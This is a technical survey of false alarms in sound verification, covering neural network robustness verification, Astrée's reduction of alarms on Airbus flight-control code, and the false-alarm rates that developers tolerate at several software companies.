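# False alarms in the sound verification of large neural networks

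## What does a sound verifier promise, and what is a false alarm?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. It descends from program verification, which does the same for ordinary software, and shares its most persistent practical problem. A tool built never to approve a faulty system will also fail to approve some systems that have no fault, and each of those failures is a false alarm. Some makers of tools for ordinary software kept the guarantee that no faulty program is approved and reduced the false alarms, in one case to zero (Astrée, an analyser that Airbus used on flight-control code). Others dropped the guarantee so that programmers would see fewer baseless warnings. Whether either approach suits neural networks depends on what the guarantee covers and why the false alarms arise.

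### Networks, regions and properties

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its nodes are arranged in layers, and each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. Verification research deals mostly with one activation function, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If V is the list of values in one layer, the values in the next are ReLU(WV + B), where W holds the weights and B the biases, which are set during training. A classifier outputs a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

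*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed an early target for verification, the 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. Among other properties, *Reluplex* proved that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Testing the network on a million such encounters would not prove this, because there are infinitely many.

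*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) defines the general form of a specification as a precondition φ, the set of inputs of interest, and a postcondition ψ, the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier must prove that f(φ), the set of all outputs that the network f produces on inputs in φ, lies inside ψ.

An engineer can write down φ for collision avoidance from knowledge of the domain. Nobody can do this for photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own, so researchers mostly check a more modest property called local robustness. It is defined for an image x₀ that the network labels correctly and a small number ε. The region is every image in which no pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x₀ by more than ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives every image in that region the same label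 as x₀. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write this as a minimisation. They subtract each rival label's score from the correct label's score, find the smallest difference anywhere in the region, and check that it is above zero. A proof of local robustness covers only the region around one chosen image, so it does not apply to a new photograph that lies outside every region checked.

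### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier is sound if it reports "proved" only when the property holds for every input in the stated region. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. Such a program lacks completeness. A complete verifier always reaches a correct yes or no, given enough time.

Definitions of completeness vary slightly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ask only that the verifier return "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though not sound. Tool builders tend to have a stricter definition in mind. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues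 (2025), the team behind PyRAT, a French verifier, describes its tool as complete for ReLU networks because it always gives a true or false result "given enough time", so it may still fail to give one within a time limit.

A soundness guarantee also applies only to the model of the network that the verifier uses. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed copy runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the real-valued function can be unsound for the deployed copy.

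Sound verifiers get their guarantee from over-approximation. The exact set of outputs f(φ) is usually too intricate to compute, so the verifier computes a simpler set that contains all of it and possibly more. If the larger set lies inside ψ, then so does f(φ), and the property is true. If the larger set extends outside ψ, the result is inconclusive, because the points outside ψ may include real outputs of the network or only points that the network can never reach.

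Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, which makes €14.20. A shopper who rounds each price up to the next whole euro gets €16, so a shopper with €15 would wrongly conclude that they cannot pay. Rounding up to the next half euro gives exactly €15, which removes the false alarm but makes the arithmetic slightly harder. With either kind of rounding, the shopper will never approve a bill they cannot pay.

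Verifiers usually lose precision more from ignoring how quantities are related than from rounding. For example, if x is any number between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. Interval arithmetic, which represents each quantity by its lowest and highest possible values, subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1]. The property "x − x ≤ 0.5" is true, but the interval extends to 1, so the analysis cannot prove the property and raises a false alarm. The possible pairs (x, x) form only the diagonal of a square, but two separate intervals describe the whole square, where the difference takes every value from −1 to 1. The same problem occurs in a neural network with one input x in [0, 1] and two hidden nodes that both compute ReLU(x), where the output is one node minus the other. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic again gives [−1, 1].

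Whether the slack matters depends on the property. The same interval is enough to prove "x − x ≤ 2". A false alarm occurs when the over-approximation adds more slack than the margin between the true behaviour and the limit.

Some verifiers also return a suspected counterexample with the alarm. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that this counterexample may be spurious, meaning that the network's actual output on it satisfies the specification.

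### Why false alarms cannot be abolished

Designers of analysers often accept false alarms from the start. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, observes that people use interval arithmetic knowing that it cannot prove every true property, even when the property is itself an interval. They could choose a more precise method, but no method removes the problem for programs in general. Program verification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every property, whether the property holds. A sound analyser that always halts must therefore leave some true properties unproved.

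*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) shows that we also cannot always know in advance which programs an analyser will handle without loss. For a fixed abstraction and starting condition, no algorithm can list all and only the programs on which the analysis gives exactly what one would get by running the program on all permitted inputs and abstracting the result. The theorem covers every abstraction except two trivial ones, the one that keeps all information and the one that reduces everything to "don't know".

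They do find a partial workaround, an algorithm that lists a set of well-behaved programs that between them compute every function in the class. This works because the precision of an analysis depends on how the code is written as well as on what it computes. An analyser loses precision on x − x but not on the constant 0, although both are the same function. Likewise, a verifier can raise more false alarms on one network than on another that computes the same function, which matters to anyone who can choose how to train the network.

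In principle, a verifier can do better on ReLU networks without loops. Every ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the verifier has fixed the state of each ReLU, the whole network is linear, and linear programming, which is standard and efficient, can decide the property. A complete verifier can therefore check every combination of states, but n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 ReLUs can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

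Katz and colleagues argued that no shortcut avoids this in the worst case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. They reduced 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, to this one. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the problem is to find an assignment that makes at least one entry in every clause true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's entries, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A small network can compute this for each clause and add up the results. With n clauses, the network can output n exactly when the formula has a solution. An additional part of the network keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1, since fractional inputs could otherwise produce n even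 when the formula has no solution.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original proof did not bound the size of the solution one would have to check and that it mishandled real-valued inputs. They repaired both parts and strengthened the result by showing that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, but this is little help for large networks.

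It follows that, unless P = NP, every sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time raises false alarms on some ReLU networks. A verifier without false alarms would prove exactly the true properties, and so would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. A complete verifier raises no false alarms if it can run to completion, but in practice users set a time limit, and a true property still unproved at the limit is a false alarm. These are worst-case results, and individual networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues completed proofs on the 300-ReLU networks because their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

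The corresponding question can be harder for other architectures. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that it is undecidable for the idealised transformer encoders that theorists usually analyse, which are related to the networks behind modern language models. With fixed-width arithmetic, as on a real computer, the question becomes decidable, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, and NEXPTIME is believed to contain far harder problems than NP.

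### Three verdicts

A verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample, or stop with neither. The third verdict, "unknown", covers both false alarms and real violations for which the verifier found no counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual competition scores verdicts. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for an unknown, a crash or a timeout. It loses 150 points for an incorrect verdict. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reported a violation, because the organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on the submitted input and looking at the output. If the output violates the property only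 when a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not penalise a rival that reported a proof for that result.

The term "false alarm" avoids an ambiguity in "false positive". In the analysis of ordinary programs, a "positive" is normally a bug report, so a false positive is a false alarm. Carpenter and Giacobazzi use the term this way, and Monniaux accordingly describes a sound analyser as one that gives no "false negatives" about bugs. But a writer who counts the proof as the positive will use "false positive" for the opposite and more dangerous error, a property wrongly declared true. Readers therefore have to check which convention an author follows.

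### Putting a number on alarms that nobody can identify

There is no direct way to count false alarms, because showing that an alarm is false means proving the property, which the verifier has just failed to do. For local robustness, however, two measurable figures give lower and upper bounds on the number of false alarms.

Certified accuracy, c, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust. The other figure comes from attacks, which are algorithms that search the region around an image for an input that changes the label. Let a be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that survive the strongest known attack. The quantity of real interest is r, the share that are correctly classified and truly robust. If the verifier is sound, every image it proves is truly robust, so c ≤ r. A truly robust image survives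 every attack, so r ≤ a. The false alarms on correctly classified images are the robust ones without a proof, r − c of the test set, and therefore

r − c ≤ a − c.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which the network classifies 800 correctly. The verifier proves 600 of those robust, so c = 60%. Attacks succeed on 130 of the other 200, which leaves 670 correctly classified images that no attack broke, so a = 67%. The 130 are real violations, so at most 70 of the 200 alarms can be false. That maximum is 7% of the test set, 35% of the alarms, and a little over 10% of the images that would then be truly robust (70 of 670). Papers that quote a "false-alarm rate" may be using any of these three denominators.

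The bound holds only if both figures are for the same network, test images and ε. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that accuracy under attack reflects a fixed set of attacks. A weak attack therefore inflates both a and the bound, which makes the verifier look worse than it is. A better attack might break 50 of the 70 open cases and lower the bound to 20.

A better verifier also gives a lower bound on the number of false alarms. If a second sound tool proved 40 of those 70 images robust, at least 40 of the first tool's alarms would be false, and only 30 would remain in doubt.

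## How did Airbus get a sound analyser down to zero alarms?

Users who only want to find bugs can skip a false alarm, but if they want a proof, somebody has to show that every remaining alarm is harmless. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) estimated that an alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines of code would mean several person-years of manual proof. General-purpose analysers typically had higher rates, raising alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the website of the group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris that built Astrée.

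Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as a division by zero, a number too large for its format, or a write past the end of an array. Blanchet and colleagues developed it on a program that had run for ten years without such an error, so they could in principle treat every alarm as a defect in the analyser. They picked an alarm, traced it back to the point where the analysis lost precision, and fixed the cause. They improved the calculation if the existing abstract domains could express the missing fact, and designed a new domain if not. One fix typically removed dozens of alarms and sometimes hundreds, because the same cause recurred across the program and each imprecise value made the calculations that used it imprecise too.

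On the main test program, which was 132,000 lines long, the earlier version of the analyser raised 1,200 false alarms. The refined version raised 11, and only 3 on some versions of the program. According to the École Normale Supérieure, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, was free of run-time errors, and it raised no alarms.

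Specialists in program analysis did that work. In *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (2007), two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe what happened when people from industry took over the last stage on another program. They analysed about 200,000 lines of control software with over 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

### From 467 alarms to 327: widening

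Loops are the hardest part of a program to analyse. Control software repeats one main loop for the whole flight, and an analyser cannot follow every pass separately, so it looks for a range of values that holds on all of them. It starts with the values before the loop, works out what one pass does to them, enlarges the range to include the result, and repeats until a pass adds nothing new. This could take millions of rounds, or never finish. The analyser uses widening to make the process finish. When a bound keeps growing, the analyser moves it outwards in one large step, which in the simplest version goes straight to infinity.

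Suppose x starts at 5 and each pass replaces it with 0.9x + 35. The true values climb towards 350 and never exceed it, but an analyser that widens the upper bound to infinity loses that limit and raises a false overflow alarm. Blanchet and colleagues instead widened the bound to the next in a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the first pass takes the upper bound from 5 to 39.5, so the analyser raises it to 100. A pass from 100 gives 125, so it raises the bound to 1,000. A pass from 1,000 gives 935, which is within the bound, so the analyser stops. The resulting range, 5 to 1,000, is almost three times as wide as necessary, but it rules out an overflow.

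In the Airbus program, a reusable piece of code called SYNC caused this problem. In one place, its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, and the analyser computed an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million, roughly 200 times wider. That output fed another copy of SYNC, and the range computed for the second copy's output covered every number the format can hold.

Delmas and Souyris could see where the ranges grew too wide, but no setting prevented it. They sent a cut-down example to the Astrée developers, who found that the analyser was widening too often. Blanchet and colleagues had already seen a similar problem with pairs of variables that depend on each other. When the range of one variable jumps, it pushes the other's range past its threshold, which pushes the first further still, and both ranges can become unbounded even though the real values settle down. The developers added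 an option to widen less often in a new version. Halving the frequency removed every SYNC alarm and cut the total to 327.

### From 327 to 11: partitioning

Nearly all the remaining alarms originated in one function, which estimates values between the entries of a table. Its last step divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. This difference is never zero, but the analyser reported a possible division by zero.

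A small table shows why. Suppose its entries are 10, 12 and 15, and R is the position of the lower of the two neighbours, so R is 0 or 1. The lower entry is then between 10 and 12, and the upper one between 12 and 15. Interval arithmetic subtracts these ranges and gets a gap between 0 and 5. This range includes zero because the subtraction ignores the link between the two entries, just as it does with x − x.

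Partitioning restores the link by treating each value of R as a separate case. If R is 0 the gap is 12 − 10 = 2, and if R is 1 it is 15 − 12 = 3, so the gap is never zero. The engineers added one directive where the code sets the position's final value and another after the position's last use. The analyser then handled each position separately and merged the results. The alarms inside the function disappeared, along with many in later code that used its output, which left 11 alarms.

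A complete verifier for ReLU networks also splits its problem into cases, but it can have vastly more of them to check. Delmas and Souyris knew which variable to split on, and that variable had only as many values as the table had positions.

The two changes together removed 456 of the 467 alarms. A high alarm count can therefore make a program look much further from a proof than it is, if the alarms share a few causes that somebody can find.

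### The last 11 alarms

At least two of the last 11 alarms were real. One concerned a possible division by zero, where the divisor was the sum of two hardware readings. The code first checks that both readings are at least 25, but they are volatile, meaning that the hardware can change them at any moment, so the division may use different values from the ones checked.

*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, a companion paper by Souyris and Delmas on the same program, describes the other. The code adds two constants and stores the sum as a signed 32-bit integer, which is too small to hold it. Most compilers handle this, but the C standard does not specify the result.

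Tuning a sound analyser should not remove a real alarm. A real alarm goes away when somebody changes the code or supplies a fact about the hardware that rules the error out. This may be why the two papers word the final result differently. Delmas and Souyris report zero alarms, while Souyris and Delmas report zero false alarms.

Facts supplied by the user need more care than directives. A directive to partition only tells the analyser where to do extra work, so a poor choice wastes time but cannot make a proof wrong. In contrast, the analyser assumes that the supplied facts are true. The engineers gave Astrée the range of every hardware input and told it that the main loop runs at most 3.6 million times. If any of these statements were false, the proof would not cover the real aircraft. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010) add in *Astrée: Proving the Absence of Runtime Errors* that users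 must recheck such statements whenever the program changes.

The engineers also had a technical reason to investigate every alarm, since one alarm can hide others. Delmas and Souyris give the example of an array with four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The program writes to cell i, where i may be anything from 0 to 10, and then divides by x, which equals 1. Astrée reports the write but not the division. But if i is above 3, the write lands outside the array and could replace x with 0.

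Nobody can predict in general what a C program will do after such a write. Astrée therefore assumes that execution stops there, and continues the analysis only for the cases in which i was between 0 and 3. This loses nothing if the alarm is false, because i is always in that range. If the alarm is real, the analysis drops some real executions, along with any later errors in them. For errors with predictable results, such as an integer overflow, Kästner and colleagues explain that Astrée keeps all the possible outcomes, so it doesn't miss later errors.

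Local robustness is easier to verify in this respect. A verifier treats the region around each image as a separate problem, so a failed proof for one image does not weaken a successful proof for another.

### Why so few changes were enough

The Airbus program is very repetitive. A tool generates most of its code from control engineers' diagrams, using a library of small hand-written components. Every program in the family runs the same loop of reading inputs, computing, writing outputs and waiting for the next clock tick. A repair to one component therefore helps wherever that component appears, and often in the next program too.

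The code also avoids much of what makes C hard to analyse. The programs that Blanchet and colleagues studied never allocate memory while running, use pointers only to pass arguments to functions, and do not use recursion, in which a function calls itself. The Astrée team was lucky that critical software already followed such rules, because the team could not ask for changes to the library. Developers of neural networks have more freedom, since certified training can adapt the network to the verifier.

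Within this narrow family, it was worth building abstract domains for particular kinds of calculation. Some counters, for example, increase by at most one per clock tick. An analysis that uses only intervals can't rule out that such a counter will overflow, so it raises an alarm. Astrée's clock domain removes the alarm by relating the counter to the number of ticks, which is limited by the length of the flight.

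Digital filters, which smooth sensor signals, needed more mathematics. The filters in these programs compute each new value from the previous two:

X′ = aX − bY + t

Here X and Y are the last two outputs, and t is a term whose size never exceeds some limit T. Intervals describe the possible pairs (X, Y) as a box. A pass through the filter rotates and skews this box, so its corners can stick out of the original. The analyser then has to enlarge the box, and the next pass pushes the corners out again. This repeats until the analysis gives no bound on X or Y.

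Blanchet and colleagues used an ellipse instead. They showed that if 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, every pair that satisfies

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

still satisfies it after another pass, as long as k ≥ (T / (1 − √b))². The values can never leave the ellipse, which gives a finite bound on each of them. In practice the domain also has to allow for rounding errors, which this formula leaves out.

Precise domains take a lot of computation, so the team used them sparingly. The octagon domain records facts of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, which made it impractical to apply to thousands of variables at once. On a program of 75,000 lines after preprocessing, Astrée formed 2,600 small groups averaging four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result. Another domain links numbers to true-or-false variables. The analysis was far too slow when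 groups contained up to 36 of these variables, but a limit of three was enough.

Before any of this could help, the Airbus engineers had to find where an alarm came from. Astrée's messages give the file, the line, the chain of function calls and the range of values that caused the problem. Delmas and Souyris worked backwards from there, writing the computed range beside each arrow in the control diagram until they found a range that jumped for no good reason. They then copied the suspect code into a small program, which took far less than six hours to analyse, and tried remedies on it.

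An engineer analysing a neural network has less information to work with. They can find the layer where the computed bounds become wide, but the individual nodes usually have no specification that would show whether that width is reasonable.

The engineers also needed the toolmakers' help to solve the SYNC problem and to remove an alarm in a second program, which formats data and lies at the edge of the family. Astrée reported that this program might read a table beyond its last meaningful entry, number 1,118. Partitioning gave the analyser the right relationship between the variables, but the alarm remained until the developers improved how two of the domains exchange information. Delmas and Souyris concluded that a tool this specialised needs a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier. The customer has to disclose details of its software, and the supplier has to be ready to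 change the analyser when the software changes.

### The same method on concurrent code

AstréeA, an extension of Astrée, was a test of whether the method would work on a harder family of programs. Airbus supplied 1.6 million lines of concurrent software, in which several threads run in turn and share memory. After four years' work, the analyser could handle the whole program, "albeit with many alarms", according to *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a project summary from the French research agency ANR. The plan was to refine the analyser, as before, until no alarms were left.

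Threads can interrupt each other at almost any point, so there are far too many orders of events to examine. AstréeA analyses each thread on its own and records which values it may write to shared memory. It then analyses all the threads again, allowing for those values, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. The method is sound, but it includes many sequences that the real scheduler would never allow.

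Miné, in *AstréeA*, reports a few tens of thousands of alarms early on, while Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, report more than 12,000. Miné and Delmas reduced the count to 1,095 on their main program, which by their count has 2.1 million lines after preprocessing. They extended the analyser to account for locks and thread priorities, added domains for data structures that the flight-control programs had not contained, and inserted 2,302 directives by hand.

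Airbus engineers then analysed two versions of a similar program for a different aircraft. It shared about 20% of its hand-written code with the main program, and the engineers could adapt many of the existing directives. The analyser still raised 8,573 alarms on one version and 10,735 on the other. Miné and Delmas say the main program had fewer alarms because more effort had gone into specialising the analyser for it.

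They also set a target above zero because they considered this software less critical than flight control. The target was one alarm per 500 lines of hand-written code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code, and they say they almost reached it. The shares of alarm-free lines they report imply the following.

| Program | Alarms | Hand-written lines per line with an alarm | Generated lines per line with an alarm |
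|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | 1,095 | about 125 | about 5,000 |
| Similar program, earlier version | 8,573 | about 32 | about 480 |
| Similar program, later version | 10,735 | about 25 | about 480 |
| Target | – | 500 | 10,000 |

The main program is within a factor of four of the target, but the similar program misses it by a factor of 15 or more, even though it has the same general structure and does much the same job. Specialising an analyser for one program evidently did not guarantee the same precision on a similar one. Generated code did much better than hand-written code in every case, which fits the experience with flight control.

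AbsInt, the German company that has sold Astrée since 2009, later added the analysis of concurrent code to the commercial version. Miné, Mauborgne and colleagues tested that version on three car-industry projects in *Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level* (2016). The smallest, about 178,000 lines, gave 698 alarms. The next, about 358,000 lines, gave 1,796 alarms about ordinary run-time errors and another 15,967 about concurrency, nearly all of them possible clashes between threads using the same data. That program mostly protects its shared data by briefly switching interrupts off, which Astrée could not yet model precisely. The largest, about 1.7 million lines, gave 7,502 alarms in all, but the analysis reached only 46% of the code.

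Astrée is still used in industry. Miné and Delmas report that by 2015 Airbus was running it on flight-control programs of up to 650,000 lines, in the most safety-critical class of aircraft software. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* also lists among Astrée's users the nuclear company Framatome and the car-parts maker Bosch, which bought a worldwide licence after a pilot project in 2018. AbsInt's *Astrée for C/C++* (2025) describes a release that handles C++ as well as C.

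## How many false alarms will engineers accept?

Unlike Airbus, most programmers who run an analyser want to find bugs rather than obtain a proof, and they can stop reading its reports as soon as doing so wastes their time. Several companies that build analysers for these programmers have published what they learned about how many false alarms users will tolerate.

Coverity began selling its bug finder, originally an academic project, in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) write that when more than about 30% of the reports are false, people ignore the tool and overlook the real bugs among the false ones. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports from its established checks. When it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it usually chose fewer false alarms.

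Developers at Microsoft wanted even fewer false alarms. For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 of them and received 375 replies. About 90% would accept a tool if 5% of its reports were false, 47% if 15% were false, and 24% if 20% were false. The developers split almost evenly between wanting fewer false alarms (49.3%) and wanting fewer missed bugs (50.7%).

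Such answers are an imperfect guide to what matters in practice. The same developers ranked reliability errors ninth among 13 problems they wanted tools to detect, but these errors caused 65% of the 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services that Christakis and Bird examined.

Google allows up to 10% of alarms to be false during code review, when colleagues check a change before it enters the shared code. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) say in a footnote to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* that the first author picked this limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers and matched the limits at other companies. Google allows no false alarms from checks that stop code from compiling.

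O'Callahan (2017) observed in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* that some groups of developers had come to tolerate high rates of false alarms, and cited praise for a very expensive tool that flagged correct code seemingly at random.

### What the percentages measure

Unlike the other two, Google counts "effective false positives", which are alarms after which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the code has a fault. One Google check warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the function recognized only one type of placeholder and these programmers had used others. When the team rewrote the message to say so, the complaints stopped and the check's rate of effective false positives fell, although the analysis had not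 changed.

A warning about a real fault can also count as an effective false positive if nobody thinks the fault is worth fixing. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a Java analyser. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640.

All these limits apply to the share of alarms that are false, which depends on the code as well as the analyser. If a program has no bugs, every alarm is false, however good the analyser is. On the Airbus control software, at least 456 of the first 467 alarms (98%) were false. A Coverity customer would have given up on such a list, but for Airbus it was the starting point for a proof.

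A 10% or 20% limit therefore makes sense for somebody looking for bugs, who wants each alarm to be worth the time it takes to read. Somebody who wants a proof cares instead about the total work, which is the number of alarms multiplied by the effort each one takes.

### Cost, trust and accumulation

Engineers neglect alarms for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. One is the time it takes to check an alarm. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an inspection takes about 10 minutes at the Chinese technology company Tencent. If the first reviewer decides that the alarm is false, a second reviewer checks it, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes, twice as long as a real bug.

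Clearer explanations reduce this burden, but some bugs are hard to explain. Coverity gave up checking for concurrency errors for many years because, although it could find them fairly easily, it could not explain them to many of its users. It instead used its most sophisticated analysis to suppress false alarms, since users don't have to understand alarms they never see.

Loss of trust does more damage, because it also affects alarms that nobody has examined yet. Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which users who distrust the tool label complicated but real bugs as false, and then trust the tool even less. A real bug that a user doesn't understand can start this circle. The first few reports matter most, because people tend to dismiss the whole tool if the first three or so are false, even if the overall false alarm rate is low.

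Google tries to prevent this by letting reviewers object. Tricorder, the system that shows analysis results during code review, puts "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons beside each result. If too many of the clicks on an analyser's results are "Not useful", the Tricorder team switches the analyser off until its author improves it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

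False alarms also accumulate. At PLDI's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005), Andy Chou of Coverity pointed out that developers fix the real bugs and leave the false alarms. Suppose an analyser raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are real. The developers fix those 80, and new code then adds 10 alarms, 8 of them real. The next report contains 30 alarms, 22 of them false. The share of false alarms has risen from 20% to 73%, although the analyser is as precise as before.

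The obvious remedy is to record which alarms people have judged false and hide them in later runs. The tool then has to recognise an old alarm after the surrounding code has changed, and Chou found that users strongly dislike seeing dismissed alarms again. Developers can also mark false alarms in the code itself. Chou reported that they were unwilling to do so until the tool had proved useful, whereas 79% of the Microsoft developers said they would add some kind of specification to their code if it improved the results.

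Hiding alarms also has risks. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) cites evidence that 50.8% of these suppressions no longer hide any warning, because the code has changed since somebody added them. A leftover suppression could hide a real vulnerability that later appears in the same place.

### Why the same alarms got different responses

Facebook found that the timing of reports can matter more than the false-alarm rate. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of using Infer, an analyser that looks for memory, concurrency and other errors. At first, Facebook ran Infer nightly on all of its Android app's code. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 of the issues and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, but the developers fixed almost none of the issues assigned to them.

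Facebook then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the results as comments in the code review. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the issues. The comments avoided two problems that developers had described with reports about old code, which forced them to drop their current work and recall a different problem, and often concerned code they no longer worked on.

This was not a controlled experiment, because the nightly list covered all existing code while the comments covered only problems that a change introduced. Developers were therefore responding to different bugs, and at a different time. Old code may contain fewer bugs that matter, because testing and use have already exposed the worst. Google's surveys suggest this too, since developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in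 the shared codebase. Even so, Facebook's false-alarm rate was the same both times, so it is hard to blame the neglect on that rate alone.

The number of false alarms engineers accept also depends on who receives them. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, sends its most reliable alarms straight to the programmer who wrote the change. It sends less certain ones to a security engineer on duty, and puts the rest on a list that security specialists search. If a specialist finds a false alarm, they explain it to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the analysis, much as Airbus engineers did with the makers of Astrée. Facebook accepts more false alarms in security analysis because a missed vulnerability could do great harm. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs.

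Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly, or not at all, to monitors that sound too often. But a nurse may have only moments to respond while caring for several patients, and may be unable to make up for a missed alarm later. Engineers can leave an analyser's alarm in a database until they have time for it, and a second person can check the first one's decision, as at Tencent. Repeated false alarms may well erode trust in both settings, but a software company cannot infer what rate its engineers can handle from the rate that is tolerable on a hospital ward.

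### Leaving some behaviour out on purpose

A tool can stay below these limits by skipping the code that causes the most false alarms. Coverity's tool could skip a function or even a whole file. It was meant to find as many errors as it could, not to prove that there were none.

Many research tools are what *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., 2015) calls "soundy". They cover all possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignore some behaviour of a few that experts know to be difficult. One example is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs a piece of text as program code. When an analyser cannot determine the text in advance, soundness requires it to assume that the text could do almost anything, including changing variables elsewhere in the program. The analyser must then discard most of what it had established, and may raise false alarms throughout the code that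 follows. A soundy analyser assumes that such a call to `eval` does nothing.

Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoided such omissions. They argue that a fully sound treatment would often make the results too vague to use. It would also slow the analysis, because a vague analysis has to track far more possibilities. They accept the omissions but want researchers to state them clearly and measure how much they matter. Almost every large JavaScript program uses `eval`, so a guarantee that holds only without `eval` may cover very few real programs.

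At the 2005 workshop, Xie, Naik and colleagues argued that the right balance depends on the consequences of a missed bug, the computation required and the time users spend on the results. In safety-critical work, where one missed bug could be catastrophic, people will put up with a slower and less convenient tool to get soundness. Under the aviation guidance document DO-333, which Chapman quotes in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, only a sound method counts as formal analysis.

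The harm from a missed error depends on how engineers use the result. If a bug finder catches 90 of 100 bugs, engineers can fix those 90, and the other 10 are no worse than before. But if engineers rely on a proof in place of some other check, an error that the analysis misses may go undetected.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Livshits and colleagues say that many uses of analysis can tolerate unsoundness, and they contrast general bug detectors with program verifiers. An omission can even be harmless, but engineers can confirm this only if they know exactly what the tool left out. For example, if an analyser ignores only `eval`, and a separate check shows that the program never uses it, the result is sound for that program. Astrée benefited similarly because the flight-control programs did not use several features that make C hard to analyse.

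Neural network verifiers that treat computer arithmetic as exact make this kind of omission. The omission is easy to state, but nobody can dismiss it by showing that a network doesn't round its numbers, because every deployed network does.

### Language models as alarm reviewers

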